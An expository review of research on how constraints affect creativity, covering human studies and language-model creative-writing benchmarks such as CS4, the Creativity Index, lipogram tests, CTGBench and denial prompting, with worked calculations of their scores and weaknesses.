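Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg reviewed 145 studies of individuals, teams and companies in *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints* (2019). They sort constraints into limits on inputs (time, money, materials), on the process (rules and procedures) and on the output (what the product must contain or achieve). Constrained writing uses output constraints. They argue that without such limits, people take the "path of least resistance" and reuse a known solution, because retrieving one is easier than finding a new one. Very strict limits, however, leave too few elements to combine in a new way.

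Creativity would then follow an inverted U, rising with the first constraints, reaching a peak and then falling. Haught-Tromp describes the far end of the curve, where there are so many requirements that each step permits only one continuation and the task is no longer creative. *Balancing Constraints and the Sweet Spot* calls the middle of the curve the "sweet spot".

For time pressure, Acar and colleagues cite several studies of employees that found such a curve. For output constraints, the support for a curve comes from qualitative case studies of an engineering design process and of research teams, and much of the other evidence concerns the effects of regulations and technical standards on companies. These settings differ greatly from writing short stories. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because almost any result will fit it unless researchers say in advance where the peak should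 be. Acar and colleagues use it to reconcile studies that found benefits, harm and no effect, arguing that each may have examined a different part of the curve. They add that expertise, motivation and other factors can move the peak.

If the hypothesis is right, it creates a problem for testing. Suppose that the quality of two writers' stories depends on the number of constraints, k, in this way (the numbers are invented):

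Writer A: 5 + 0.8k − 0.1k²

Writer B: 4 + 0.8k − 0.05k²

A scores highest with four constraints and B with eight. With two constraints, A scores 6.2 and B 5.4, but with eight, A scores 5.0 and B 7.2. Which is the better writer depends on how many constraints the examiner chose, and a test with a single fixed number would not show this.

The broadest statistical evidence comes from *(Re)thinking outside the box* (Damadzic, Winchester and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 111 published and unpublished studies. It found a significant positive relationship between constraints and creativity, though the size of the relationship varied substantially with the type of constraint, the study design and how researchers defined and measured creativity. Damadzic and colleagues conclude that differences in method explain the conflicting findings better than differences between constraints do.

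That makes it risky to apply the average to a new kind of task. Publication bias is also a danger, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Sio and co-authors analysed 169 studies of creativity training, a related field, and criticise earlier meta-analyses there for overlooking this bias. Damadzic and colleagues at least included unpublished work. On balance, it seems likely that moderate constraints on a task often help people, but nobody can say in general by how much.

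### Constraint as an aid and constraint as a test

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns whether constraints raise creativity on average. That matters to a teacher or a writer with a deadline, but an examiner needs to know whether people differ in how well they work under constraints, and whether those who work well under them also do more creative work elsewhere.

Whether constraints help or hurt writers on average has no direct bearing on whether they make a good test. If a constraint added exactly one point to everyone's rating, a writer who would have scored 4 would score 5, and one who would have scored 6 would score 7. The ranking and the gap would stay the same, so the examiner would learn no more than from free writing. A hard mathematics exam lowers everyone's marks but may still separate the candidates better than an easy one.

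A test that uses constraints can tell people apart only if they perform differently under them, and the best evidence that they do comes from knitting. In *Focus! Creative Success Is Enjoyed Through Restricted Choice*, Sellier and Dahl gave 76 recreational knitters a week to make a scarf for a three-year-old girl, with some choosing yarn from a moderate selection and others from an extensive one. They counted knitters as experienced if they could knit cables, a stitch that looks like twisted rope. Expert judges rated experienced knitters' scarves as more creative when the selection was smaller, but its size made little difference for inexperienced knitters. Both groups felt more creative with more yarn to choose from, so people's own impressions are a poor guide to whether a constraint has helped them.

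In a chapter of Ambrose and Sternberg's *Creative Intelligence in the 21st Century* (2016), Haught-Tromp offers a reason why experts might benefit most from constraints: they have the most tried solutions to fall back on. Acar and colleagues suggest instead that constraints do more for people who are less able to search widely for solutions, but they know of no study that tests this directly. In *Designing the Solution*, Moreau and Dahl (2005) found that restricting people's materials encouraged more creative thinking only if they were not short of time.

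These are differences between groups and situations. A test of individuals also requires that people who do well with one set of constraints do well with another. A useful test should also produce a wide spread of scores, and Haught-Tromp's figures give no consistent sign that constraints widen it. The standard deviation of the ratings fell from 1.08 without the constraint to 0.93 with it in the first experiment, and rose from 0.81 to 1.05 in the second.

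Stable differences between people in constrained-writing scores would not be enough to show that the scores measure creativity. People also differ reliably in how fast they solve crosswords, but that would be a poor way to choose a novelist. Researchers would have to show that the scores predict other kinds of creative work. They could give a few hundred writers some constrained tasks, collect independent evidence of their creative achievement, such as expert ratings of their published work, and test whether the two are correlated. They would also have to check that the constrained tasks predict achievement better than a sample of free writing or a vocabulary test does.

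The nearest result comes from a 2000 study by Fintan Costello and Mark Keane, mentioned by Haught-Tromp, in which people's skill in working with constraints correlated with their performance on a problem that required them to combine concepts. Both measures came from the same verbal task, so the correlation is not evidence about creativity in writing stories, let alone over a career. Herrmann, Goldschmidt and Miron-Spektor observe in *The Ins and Outs of the Constraint-Creativity Relationship* that most studies look at the type or severity of the constraint, which helps to explain why there is so little evidence. Such studies can show which constraints help, but they are not designed to show which people are creative.

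### Whether a model has a habit to break

All of these experiments used people. Whether the explanation carries over to language models depends on which part of it one has in mind.

If constraints help people by blocking the first answer that comes to mind, they might help models even more, because a model's first answer is so often the same. Few people are as predictable as the models that kept returning to "inky sky" and "quasar". On this view, constraints can help both models, whose habits come from training, and people, whose habits come from experience, as long as the usual answers crowd out better ones and the constraint removes them.

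The opposing argument is that forbidding the most familiar answer may only lead to the second most familiar one. For example, a model asked for a story about loss might write about a funeral with probability 0.6, a hospital with probability 0.3 and missing luggage with probability 0.1. If the request forbids funerals and the other two options keep their relative odds, their probabilities rise to 0.75 for the hospital and 0.25 for the luggage. A person can also settle for the hospital, but one who finds that choice boring or embarrassing has a reason to keep looking.

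Much of the human explanation also depends on human limitations and feelings. Sellier and Dahl argue that knitters with less yarn to choose from made better scarves because they could focus and so enjoyed the work more. Acar and colleagues describe moderate constraints as a challenge that motivates people. Haught-Tromp cites a study in which constraints helped only participants who were already motivated. It is unclear what in a model would correspond to enjoyment or motivation. There is also little reason to think that an open request overwhelms a model as a blank page can overwhelm a writer, since the model computes a probability for every possible next token however narrow the request is. A model that drafts and rejects several plans before it answers does carry out a kind of search, which a narrower request might improve, but this would need testing.

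The argument from habit therefore applies better to models than the argument from an unmanageable search. A version of the greeting-card experiment could test both. The same model would write with and without required nouns, in separate conversations, and judges would rate the results without knowing which were which. Higher ratings for the constrained texts would show that constraints help models write, but not whether they reveal which model is more creative. Benchmark designers also use constraints to keep a model from reusing a known story, a reason that does not depend on habits.

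## Using many constraints to stop a model from reusing known stories

A model asked for a story about a dragon can do well by retelling one of the many dragon stories in its training corpus, some of which are excellent. If the story must also involve love and the sea, fewer of those stories fit. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a benchmark whose prompts contain up to 39 constraints.

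### Fewer stories to copy

A good story written under few constraints is weak evidence of creativity, because the model may have copied it. Each extra constraint rules out some of the stories in the training corpus, until none fits and the model has to invent one. Quality should then fall much more for a model that relied on copying than for an inventive one. Atmakuru and colleagues therefore treat a slow fall in quality as a sign of creativity. They chose this indirect method because searching the corpus for copies takes a lot of resources, can miss retold stories and is impossible when the corpus is private.

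A rough calculation shows how quickly the supply of suitable stories could run out. In *UNSPECIFIC* (2026), Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, a team that includes two of the CS4 researchers, had GPT-4.1 Mini write stories from a one-sentence task without seeing any constraints. These stories still met about 30 per cent of the constraints that the team had derived from a human story on the same task. Suppose, then, that any story on a subject has a 30 per cent chance of meeting each constraint, that these chances are independent, and that the corpus contains a million stories on the subject. The expected number that meet all k constraints is

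stories left = 1,000,000 × 0.3^k

With 7 constraints, about 219 stories are left. With 15, the expected number is 0.014, so there are probably none. Real constraints are not independent, since a story with a spaceship crew is more likely to have a view of Earth, so the true number would fall more slowly. Still, stories that meet every constraint probably run out well before 39. After that, a model that copies a story must alter it to meet the constraints it doesn't already satisfy.

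### From instructions to stories

GPT-4 wrote the constraints for CS4 in two ways, with 50 instructions for each. In the instruction-based method, it was given only a story idea from Kindlepreneur, a website for authors, and made up the constraints. For a story about two people trying to keep their relationship intact as they age, the constraints included learning a new skill together and celebrating a 40th anniversary. The researchers kept to realistic fiction because ChatGPT tended to write fantasy, in which almost any set of requirements is easy to meet.

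In the story-based method, GPT-4 also received a human-written story from WritingPrompts, a public collection, and derived the constraints from it, so it is very likely that at least one story can satisfy them all. In an early version, GPT-4 turned each sentence of the story into a constraint, and a model could almost rebuild the original by joining the constraints. The researchers then asked for constraints that each covered several sentences, in a different order from the story and without proper nouns. A constraint about Danny walking through a ship called the Depth Reaver became "Start the story with a bored astronaut in a spaceship."

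Each of the 100 instructions comes with sets of 7, 15, 23, 31 and 39 constraints, which makes 500 prompts. Each set contains all the constraints in the smaller sets.

GPT-4 first writes a base story of up to 500 words from the instruction alone, and the tested model then revises it to meet the constraints, again in about 500 words. Revisions of the same story are easier to compare than unrelated stories. The base story is also meant to keep a model from reciting the human story behind the constraints if it has memorized that story.

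GPT-3.5 Turbo judges whether the story meets each constraint, counting partial success as failure. It also rates the story's coherence out of 5 while comparing it with another story written for the same instruction with 23 constraints. The researchers added this comparison because the judge gave too many top marks without it.

### Two scores for six small models

The first score, Quality Under n Constraints (QUC), combines the judge's two verdicts:

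QUC at n constraints = (coherence ÷ 5) × constraint satisfaction

A story that scores 4 out of 5 for coherence and meets 60 per cent of its constraints gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Multiplying the two penalizes both a model that writes a smooth story but ignores the constraints and one that lists the required elements without connecting them. Models differ in which of these faults they show. When the number of constraints rose from 7 to 23, LLaMA-2's stories stayed about equally coherent but met 25 per cent fewer of the constraints.

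The other score, the Relative Creativity Score (RCS), measures how far quality falls:

RCS = QUC at 7 constraints − QUC at 39 constraints

A lower RCS is supposed to mean more creativity. The table shows the results for story-based constraints. The QUC at 7 constraints is the sum of the two published scores, and the last column is RCS divided by that sum.

| Model | QUC at 7 | QUC at 39 | RCS | Share of quality lost |
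|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.6299 | 0.4768 | 0.1531 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.7021 | 0.4720 | 0.2301 | 33% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.6664 | 0.3736 | 0.2928 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B Base | 0.3795 | 0.1988 | 0.1807 | 48% |
| OLMo-7B SFT | 0.5458 | 0.3263 | 0.2195 | 40% |
| OLMo-7B Instruct | 0.7095 | 0.3700 | 0.3395 | 48% |

RCS is misleading on its own. OLMo Base has a better RCS than Mistral, although its stories score less than half as high as Mistral's at 39 constraints. Its score fell less because it started lower. A model that wrote gibberish at every level would have an RCS of zero, which is better than the RCS of any model in the table. Dividing the loss by the starting score corrects this, since OLMo Base lost 48 per cent of its quality and Mistral lost 33 per cent.

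Even Gemma's lead over Mistral is doubtful. Mistral scored higher with 7 constraints and almost the same with 39, so one could reasonably call it the better writer. Its RCS is worse only because its score with 7 constraints was higher. With the instruction-based constraints, Mistral was slightly ahead on both measures, with a QUC of 0.6049 against 0.5933 and an RCS of 0.2131 against 0.2273. Its stories were also longer, with a median of 818 words against Gemma's 533, although the prompt asked for about 500. A longer story gives a model more room to meet the constraints.

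### OLMo before and after preference training

OLMo is useful for studying training because its developers released it at several stages. The Base model has had no post-training. The SFT model has learned from example answers, and the Instruct model from human preferences as well. Preference training helped much more when there were few constraints:

| Constraints | SFT | Instruct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
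| Story-based, 7 | 0.5458 | 0.7095 | 0.1637 |
| Story-based, 39 | 0.3263 | 0.3700 | 0.0437 |
| Instruction-based, 7 | 0.6399 | 0.7242 | 0.0843 |
| Instruction-based, 39 | 0.3036 | 0.3054 | 0.0018 |

Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches a model to choose the better stories from its training corpus. When only one relevant story is left, or none, the model has nothing to choose between and the advantage disappears. The small remaining gain may not reflect better writing, because the Instruct model ignored the word limit. Its story-based texts had a median length of 843 words, compared with 572 for the SFT model.

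The same numbers also fit a simpler explanation. A task with 39 constraints may be too hard for any model of this size, and if both models fail, the test can't reveal a difference in skill. People who rate answers also rarely see requests with dozens of requirements, so preference training probably gives a model little practice with them.

### Other reasons for quality to fall

More constraints leave fewer stories to copy, but they also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to copying. A 500-word story with 39 constraints has about 13 words for each. A human writer who copied nothing would probably do worse with 39 constraints than with 7. Atmakuru and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people, so nobody knows how much worse such a writer would do. If the quality of professional writers' stories fell by a third, as it did for Mistral, then Mistral's decline would not be evidence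 of copying.

With few constraints, the tested model can leave most of GPT-4's base story unchanged, so its score partly reflects GPT-4's coherence. With 39 constraints, it has to replace much more of that text with its own. Part of the fall in score may therefore reflect how much worse a small model writes than GPT-4. The model also has little need to recall a story from its training corpus when the prompt already contains one.

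Constraints taken from a good human story can supply a plot. Each one rules out stories in the corpus, but it also gives the model another piece of the original story. Sharma and colleagues point out that models could often reconstruct the original text by rearranging such constraints and adding transitions.

Atmakuru and colleagues also concede that their scores mix originality with instruction following. A model that writes original stories but ignores instructions would get a low QUC. They say that comparing such a model's stories directly with the training data might be "expensive but necessary".

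A better experiment would hold the number of constraints fixed and vary how unusual the combination is. One set of 39 could describe a conventional wedding comedy in detail, and another could ask for equally simple things that have never appeared together. Only the second set would leave the model without stories to copy. If models did equally well on both, a lack of stories to copy could not explain the fall in quality. CS4 changes only the number of constraints, so it cannot show whether quality falls because the model has fewer stories to copy or because it has more instructions to follow.

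### Newer models and the copied constraint

The six models in the table all have about seven billion parameters and were outdated by 2026. Researchers still use the benchmark, though again mostly on small models. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used CS4 and another story test to find the internal components that matter most for creative writing in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced one component's output at a time with its average value and recorded how far the creativity scores fell. Replacing the output of some of the most important components also made the models answer more factual questions correctly, which suggests that models use some of the same components to invent stories and to invent facts. But a component that raises a CS4 score may help with following instructions rather than with creativity.

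Sharma and colleagues tested newer and larger models with 39 constraints, though as a test of instruction following. They derived the constraints from WritingPrompts stories. If a story written without the constraints already met one of them, they replaced that constraint. The models wrote about 500 words, and two model judges scored the results. The last column below multiplies coherence by constraint satisfaction, as QUC does. The numbers are not comparable with those in the CS4 table because the judges, constraints and comparison story were different.

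| Model | Constraints met | Met by a summary | Coherence (out of 5) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.6% | 25.9% | 3.50 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7% | 57.4% | 3.24 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.4% | 31.4% | 2.56 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.5% | 25.1% | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3 8B | 45.2% | 19.1% | 2.16 | 0.20 |

GPT-5 Mini met nearly all 39 constraints, so meeting that many is no longer difficult for a strong model. The test still separates small models from large ones but hardly separates the top two. Sharma and colleagues always used 39 constraints, so their results also do not show how quickly the quality of newer models falls as constraints are added.

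A model can meet a constraint with only a passing mention. In one of the human stories, fine china and scented candles clatter to the floor. The constraint derived from it requires broken fine china and scented candles, so a model only has to repeat the phrase. To detect this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini summarize each story to a quarter of its length and then checked which constraints the summary still met. The share of constraints met fell to 57.4 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and to 25.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

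These figures exaggerate the problem, because a summary of about 125 words has little room to meet 39 constraints. When Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-5 Mini to write a story of that length directly, it met 63.9 per cent of the constraints. In the same run, its full stories met 94.6 per cent and their summaries 56.2 per cent, so length alone can account for about 31 of the 38 points lost. For Llama-3 8B, direct short stories met 32.2 per cent and summaries only 16.8 per cent, which is a much clearer sign that its full stories met some constraints only in passing. The check did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear how much of its larger drop came from length.

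Sharma and colleagues also tried constraints that two similar human stories have in common. These are less specific, so a model has to supply more details itself. The summaries then met more of the constraints, 69.9 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 44.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But vaguer constraints also fit more of the stories already in the corpus. A benchmark designer therefore has to choose between specific constraints, which give away part of a plot, and vaguer ones, which do less to rule out known stories.

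### Searching the web for matching text

The direct alternative is to look for the copied text. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), Lu, Sclar and colleagues introduced the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text someone could assemble from passages already on the web. It starts from a quantity called L-uniqueness:

L-uniqueness = words that are in no matching sequence of L or more words ÷ all words in the text

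The Creativity Index is the sum of these values over a range of lengths L. Suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear together on the web, and the sentence contains no other match of five or more words. For L = 5 and L = 6, only the last four words are unique, so the value is 0.4 each time. For L = 7, there is no match, so the value is 1. The three values add up to 1.8, whereas a sentence with no matches would score 3.

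Checking every possible sequence against the web would take too long, so the search program reuses earlier matches. If "the cat sat on the mat" occurs somewhere, then "cat sat on the mat" must occur there too, so the program can continue from the end of the match without starting again. It makes at most twice as many lookups as there are words in the text. It can also find close paraphrases by comparing the meanings of the words.

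Lu and colleagues gave models the first sentence of a human text and asked them to continue it as a novel, poem or speech. They then searched 900 million web documents for exact matches. The index was higher for human writers than for models by 52.2 per cent in novels, 31.1 per cent in poems and 115.3 per cent in speeches. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap in novels grew to 102.5 per cent. The models included ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, which are now old, and the human writers were professionals and famous speakers.

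Preference training lowered the index by an average of 30.1 per cent when only exact matches counted and 8.9 per cent when paraphrases counted too. This fits the suggestion in CS4 that such training teaches models to choose from existing material. But the smaller drop with paraphrases suggests that much of the change is in wording. Models may have learned to use a style that raters like, whatever the story is about.

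The index depends on having the right documents to search. Famous human texts are on the web, so Lu and colleagues had to remove every document that quoted them, or Hemingway would have scored zero. For models, the problem is missing documents. The collection they searched ended two years before GPT-4's training data did, so anything GPT-4 copied from newer or private text would have counted as original. As a substitute for the missing documents, they had three other recent models generate a large body of text and searched it for matches. On this measure, the index of human novelists was 30.3 per cent higher than GPT-4's.

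A high index does not mean good writing, since nonsense would get the top score. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the index as one of eight creativity tasks for 17 models and found that measures of novelty often had weak or negative correlations with its other measures. Even the paraphrase search can miss a borrowed plot, because it compares short passages rather than whole stories. Constraints can at least make a borrowed plot harder to use, even when nobody can search the corpus.

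The two methods would work well together. Lu and colleagues note that OLMo's training data are public, so researchers could search them for passages from the stories OLMo wrote for CS4. If the argument behind CS4 is right, the overlap should shrink as the number of constraints grows, and the models whose stories worsen fastest should be the ones that copied most when they had only seven constraints.

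### Uncommon prompts and uncommon answers

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a more general account of what creativity tests have in common. They imagine a distribution that assigns a probability to every pair of a prompt and an answer, according to how common such pairs are in some body of text. Common pairs form the peak of the distribution, and rare ones form its long tail. A pair's probability is the product of two others:

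P(prompt and answer) = P(prompt) × P(answer, given the prompt)

A pair can therefore be rare because of its prompt, its answer or both. Competition problems that need unusual methods have rare prompts. An instruction to be creative mainly makes the answers rarer. Constraints should make the answers rarer and also the prompts, since few people have ever asked for a story that combines a coastal town, flashbacks to youth and a 40th anniversary.

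To test the account, Wang and colleagues gave 15 benchmarks to 26 models whose parameters anyone can download. Ten of the benchmarks were for writing, two for mathematics and three for general questions. For writing, a separate model trained to predict human preferences scored the quality of most answers. Novelty was again the share of four-word sequences missing from the Pile, but Wang and colleagues calculated it for prompts as well as answers and combined the two:

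prompt score = √(novelty of the prompt × average novelty of all models' answers)

A model's creativity on a benchmark is then the average, over all prompts, of the prompt's score times the quality of the model's answer. An answer whose quality is 0.1 higher adds 0.09 to the total before averaging if the prompt's score is 0.9, but only 0.02 if it is 0.2. This difference follows from multiplying novelty by quality and is not evidence that people judge creativity the same way.

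The creativity benchmarks had more novel prompts and answers than the ordinary ones. Among the writing benchmarks, the difference was statistically clear but modest. Wang and colleagues compared the share of examples in each group that fell below each level of novelty, and the shares differed by at most 11 percentage points for prompts and 19 for answers. The benchmarks also differ in much more than their constraints. A stronger test would add constraints to the same prompts one at a time, as CS4 does, and measure novelty at each step.

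### Agreement with readers' rankings

Wang and colleagues then asked whether performance on rare prompts matches what people prefer. They divided each benchmark's prompts into five equal groups by novelty and ranked the models by average quality within each group. They compared each ranking with LM Arena's creative-writing ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The results were clearest on Arena-Hard Creative Writing, a set of writing prompts, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

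| Group of prompts | Arena-Hard Creative Writing | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Least novel | 0.152 | 0.099 |
| Second | 0.091 | 0.154 |
| Third | 0.061 | 0.175 |
| Fourth | 0.394 | 0.396 |
| Most novel | 0.333 | 0.222 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.394 means that the two rankings put about 70 per cent of pairs of models in the same order. At 0.061, they agree on 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. On both benchmarks, the more novel prompts produced rankings closer to readers' preferences, although agreement was highest in the fourth group.

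The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Only 18 of the 26 models had an Arena rating. With 18 models, tau has a standard error of about 0.17 when two rankings are unrelated, so differences between single groups could easily be due to chance, though the upward trend remained significant when Wang and colleagues used ten groups. Of six other benchmarks, three had higher agreement for the most novel group than for the least novel, one had the same agreement for both, and two had lower agreement for the most novel group. It is also odd that rare science questions predict which models write good stories, unless both depend on general ability.

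The study also included three sets of 50 CS4 prompts, with the labels "standard", "light" and "mid". Here are the results for whole writing benchmarks, from most to least novel:

| Benchmark | Average prompt score | Agreement with LM Arena (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard Creative Writing | 0.646 | 0.368 |
| CS4, mid | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| CS4, light | 0.310 | 0.357 |
| BookMIA | 0.274 | 0.497 |
| StoryGen | 0.255 | 0.485 |
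| Alpaca | 0.244 | 0.158 |
| CS4, standard | 0.221 | 0.310 |
| TinyStories | 0.176 | 0.333 |

Across these benchmarks, novelty was only weakly related to agreement with readers (rank correlation 0.26, not significant). BookMIA, which uses ordinary passages from books, agreed with readers better than any of the CS4 sets did, so CS4's prompts do not seem especially good at identifying the models whose writing people prefer. However, Wang and colleagues measured only the quality of the answers and did not calculate QUC or RCS, which might do better or worse.

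They recommend a measure called q@Tail, a model's average quality on the most novel part of a benchmark, such as the top quarter. It takes little extra work because it needs no new prompts. They used it to check ten methods meant to make models more creative, on four models with about eight billion parameters. Without any of these methods, average quality on the most novel quarter was 0.474. Giving the model a persona raised overall novelty by 8 per cent but lowered this figure to 0.421. Only min-p sampling, which discards very unlikely tokens before each draw, improved quality on the novel quarter, raising it to 0.558, but it reduced overall novelty by 16 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, reached 0.610 without any of these methods.

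### Rare prompts and hard prompts

Rare prompts might also be hard ones, and a test built from them would then mainly measure skill at hard tasks. Wang and colleagues checked this by counting how many items were in both the hardest fifth and the most novel fifth of the same benchmark. In MATH, a collection of competition problems, the overlap was 7 per cent, compared with 17 per cent between the hardest problems and a random selection. About a third of the most novel problems came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. In a set of English reading exams, the overlap was 23 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for a random selection. When they defined difficulty by how badly models performed, the overlap was 20 per cent for another mathematics benchmark and 25 per cent for a writing benchmark, both close to the 20 per cent expected by chance.

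Novelty and difficulty are different properties, at least when novelty means unusual wording. An easy sum can be about an unusual object, and a very hard problem can be stated in familiar phrases. But CS4 does not separate them, because going from 7 to 39 constraints makes a prompt both rarer and harder.

### Copying rare words from the prompt

A prompt full of rare words could also make an unoriginal story look novel. If a model copies an unusual word from the prompt, the word appears in four different four-word sequences, and all four may be missing from the Pile. A 500-word story contains 497 such sequences. Suppose that a model inserts k rare words, well apart from each other, without changing the length of the story, and that a share b of the sequences was missing already. The expected increase in novelty is then

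increase = 4k(1 − b) ÷ 497

If half of the sequences were already missing, copying ten words from the prompt would raise the story's novelty from 0.50 to 0.54, and copying 39 would raise it to about 0.66. With a quality of 0.7, copying 39 words would raise novelty times quality from 0.35 to 0.46, so the story would look almost a third more creative only because the model had repeated words from the prompt. The Creativity Index has a similar weakness, because an inserted word breaks up any match that would have spanned it.

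In the study by Wang and colleagues, a model gains almost nothing by being the only one to copy words from the prompt. All models receive the same prompt score, which uses the average novelty of their answers. If one model out of 26 copied all 39 words, this average would rise by only 0.006, and every model would benefit equally. If all the models copied them, the prompt would count as more novel. With a prompt novelty of 0.6, its score would rise from 0.55 to 0.63, even though no model had invented more. An appendix describes the novelty of an answer as that of the prompt and answer joined together. If novelty is calculated this way, rare words in the prompt count twice even when no model repeats them.

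It is uncertain how much copying from the prompt raises novelty scores in practice. Lu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Creativity Index was slightly higher when the prompt contained more sentences from a human text, and thought that ChatGPT had probably copied from them. The difference was not statistically significant, and those prompts were ordinary prose, not lists of odd requirements. Researchers could check for this effect by leaving out every sequence that contains a distinctive word from the prompt before calculating a story's novelty. They could also have a program insert the required words into a stock story, and credit models only for novelty beyond that story's.

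## Forbidden letters, forbidden techniques and required words

CS4 uses dozens of content constraints at once. Other tests ban a single letter, forbid a programming technique once a model has used it, or require just three particular words to appear. These constraints test different abilities, and some are much easier to check than others.

### Writing without the letter e

A language model can't see whether a word contains an e, as a person can, because software converts text into tokens before the model receives it, and each token arrives as a number. The number for "the" doesn't show that the word is spelled t, h, e, so the model has to learn spellings indirectly from its training text. To write without the letter e, it must also avoid many of the words that its training made most probable.

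A single e is enough to fail a test that forbids the letter. If a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of using an e in each word, and these slips are independent, the chance that a 300-word text contains none is 0.995^300, or about 22 per cent.

Roush, Basu and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem with a filter, described in *Most Language Models can be Poets too*. Before the model chooses each token, their program, Constrained Text Generation Studio, removes every option that would break the rule. They tested it with GPT-2, an early model, on books written without the letter e. Without the filter, the model broke the rule 28.2 per cent of the time. Further training on such books reduced this to 0.5 per cent, and four times as much training reduced it only to 0.3 per cent. The filter reduced it to zero without further training.

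A perfect score on a lipogram may therefore come from the filter rather than the model. The filter also does not guarantee good text. Roush and colleagues found that filtered models were more likely to produce gibberish, repetition or computer code.

The filter works for a banned letter such as e because a word contains an e only if one of its tokens does. Rules about whole words are harder to enforce. If every word must have more than three letters, a filter that checks tokens separately will block the "ing" that completes "walking". Metre is hard to enforce for the same reason, since a token need not be a whole word or even a whole syllable. The program looks up syllables and stress in a pronouncing dictionary, but stress can depend on the part of speech, as with "record", which is stressed on the first syllable as a noun and the second as a verb.

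*Gatsby without the 'E'* (Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) showed that passing the letter check reveals little about the quality of the writing. The study used several methods to rewrite *The Great Gatsby*, in which 37.5 per cent of the words contain an e. All of them passed the check, including a program that just deleted the letter and produced "my fathr gav m som advic". Models simply told to avoid the letter often deleted it from words too.

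The researchers therefore measured quality separately. On their scale of grammatical mistakes, the version with deleted letters scored 29.26 and the best model's version 1.08, slightly better than Fitzgerald's 1.19. The gap was smaller on their measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical: the version with deleted letters scored 0.61 and the model's 0.71. The model's opening sentence is fluent, but it replaces the one piece of advice that the narrator still thinks about with the statement that his father has "a lot of wisdom".

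Newer models still fail at lipograms, sometimes because they refuse the task or restate the rule. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorts 5,267 failures by 15 models into types. Of GPT-5.4 Pro's 431 failures, 397 were refusals that used the forbidden letter while explaining that the task was not feasible. Claude Opus 4.7 had 146 failures, and in 46 of them it broke the rule by restating it, as a model would by announcing "a text without the letter e". An automatic check correctly rejects these answers, but they are weak evidence of whether the model can write without the letter.

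AI companies also use verse forms to advertise their models. OpenAI's August 2025 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, says the model is more reliable at "sustaining unrhymed iambic pentameter or free verse that flows naturally". A reader can at least count the syllables in iambic pentameter, but free verse has no fixed metre, so whether it "flows naturally" is entirely a matter of judgement.

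### Rules that depend on the whole text

A letter ban applies to every word in the same way, but other formal rules require a writer to think ahead. *CTGBench* (Weng, Weng and Cheng) gives the example of five tips whose last letters spell "FRUIT". The writer has to steer each sentence towards a word that ends in the right letter, but a model chooses the first words of a sentence before the last.

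The benchmark has three kinds of constraint. Local constraints apply word by word, such as starting every word with A. Global constraints apply to the whole text, such as using exactly 20 words. Hybrid constraints combine one of each, as in a 300-character film review without the letter e. A program checked 97 per cent of the 1,837 test prompts and a model judge checked the rest. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model passed. The last column is the product of the local and global rates, which is the expected hybrid rate if the two constraints were independent and each were as hard in combination as alone.

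| Model | Local | Global | Hybrid | Local × global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 | 11.1 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3 | 22.8 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.2 | 15.0 | 13.1 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6 | 24.6 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2 | 45.2 | 25.1 | 34.4 |

Weng and colleagues attribute the failures to "planning myopia", the difficulty of choosing early words to suit later ones. This fits the gap between the local and global columns. It also fits their experiment in which training the smaller Llama model on successful answers raised its local score by 19.4 points but its global score by only 3.3. For most of the models, two separate chances to fail predict the hybrid results fairly well, so they need no further explanation. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly worse than its two separate scores suggest.

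The models could write at most 512 tokens per answer, which left little room to draft, count and revise. A model that can do this before answering might perform much better.

Many of the failures were well written. On a scale from 1 to 3, a model judge gave failed answers an average of 2.42 for coherence and successful ones 2.90. When asked for a sentence in which every word ends in -ly, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a fluent one that failed because it included the word "flows". Formal constraints like these measure spelling, counting and planning, and someone could be very good at all three without having any ideas for a story.

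### Banning the solution a model has just used

A prohibition is meant to break a habit. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, applied this idea to programming with a method they call denial prompting. (Yining Lu led this team, not the Ximing Lu of the Creativity Index.)

In one of their problems, a program receives an even number of integers, has to pair them up as the coordinates of points, and must make the shortest possible route through all the points. Given 1, 10, 2 and 11, it can sort them and use the smaller half as x-coordinates and the larger half as y-coordinates. This gives the points (1, 10) and (2, 11), which are 2 apart if the route follows grid lines. Denial prompting then works as follows:

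1. GPT-4 writes a solution.
2. In a separate request, GPT-4 lists the techniques in that solution, choosing from a fixed list that includes loops, recursion and sorting.
3. The procedure randomly selects one technique from this list that it has not already banned, and adds a ban on it to the problem.
4. GPT-4 tries again under the new rules, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

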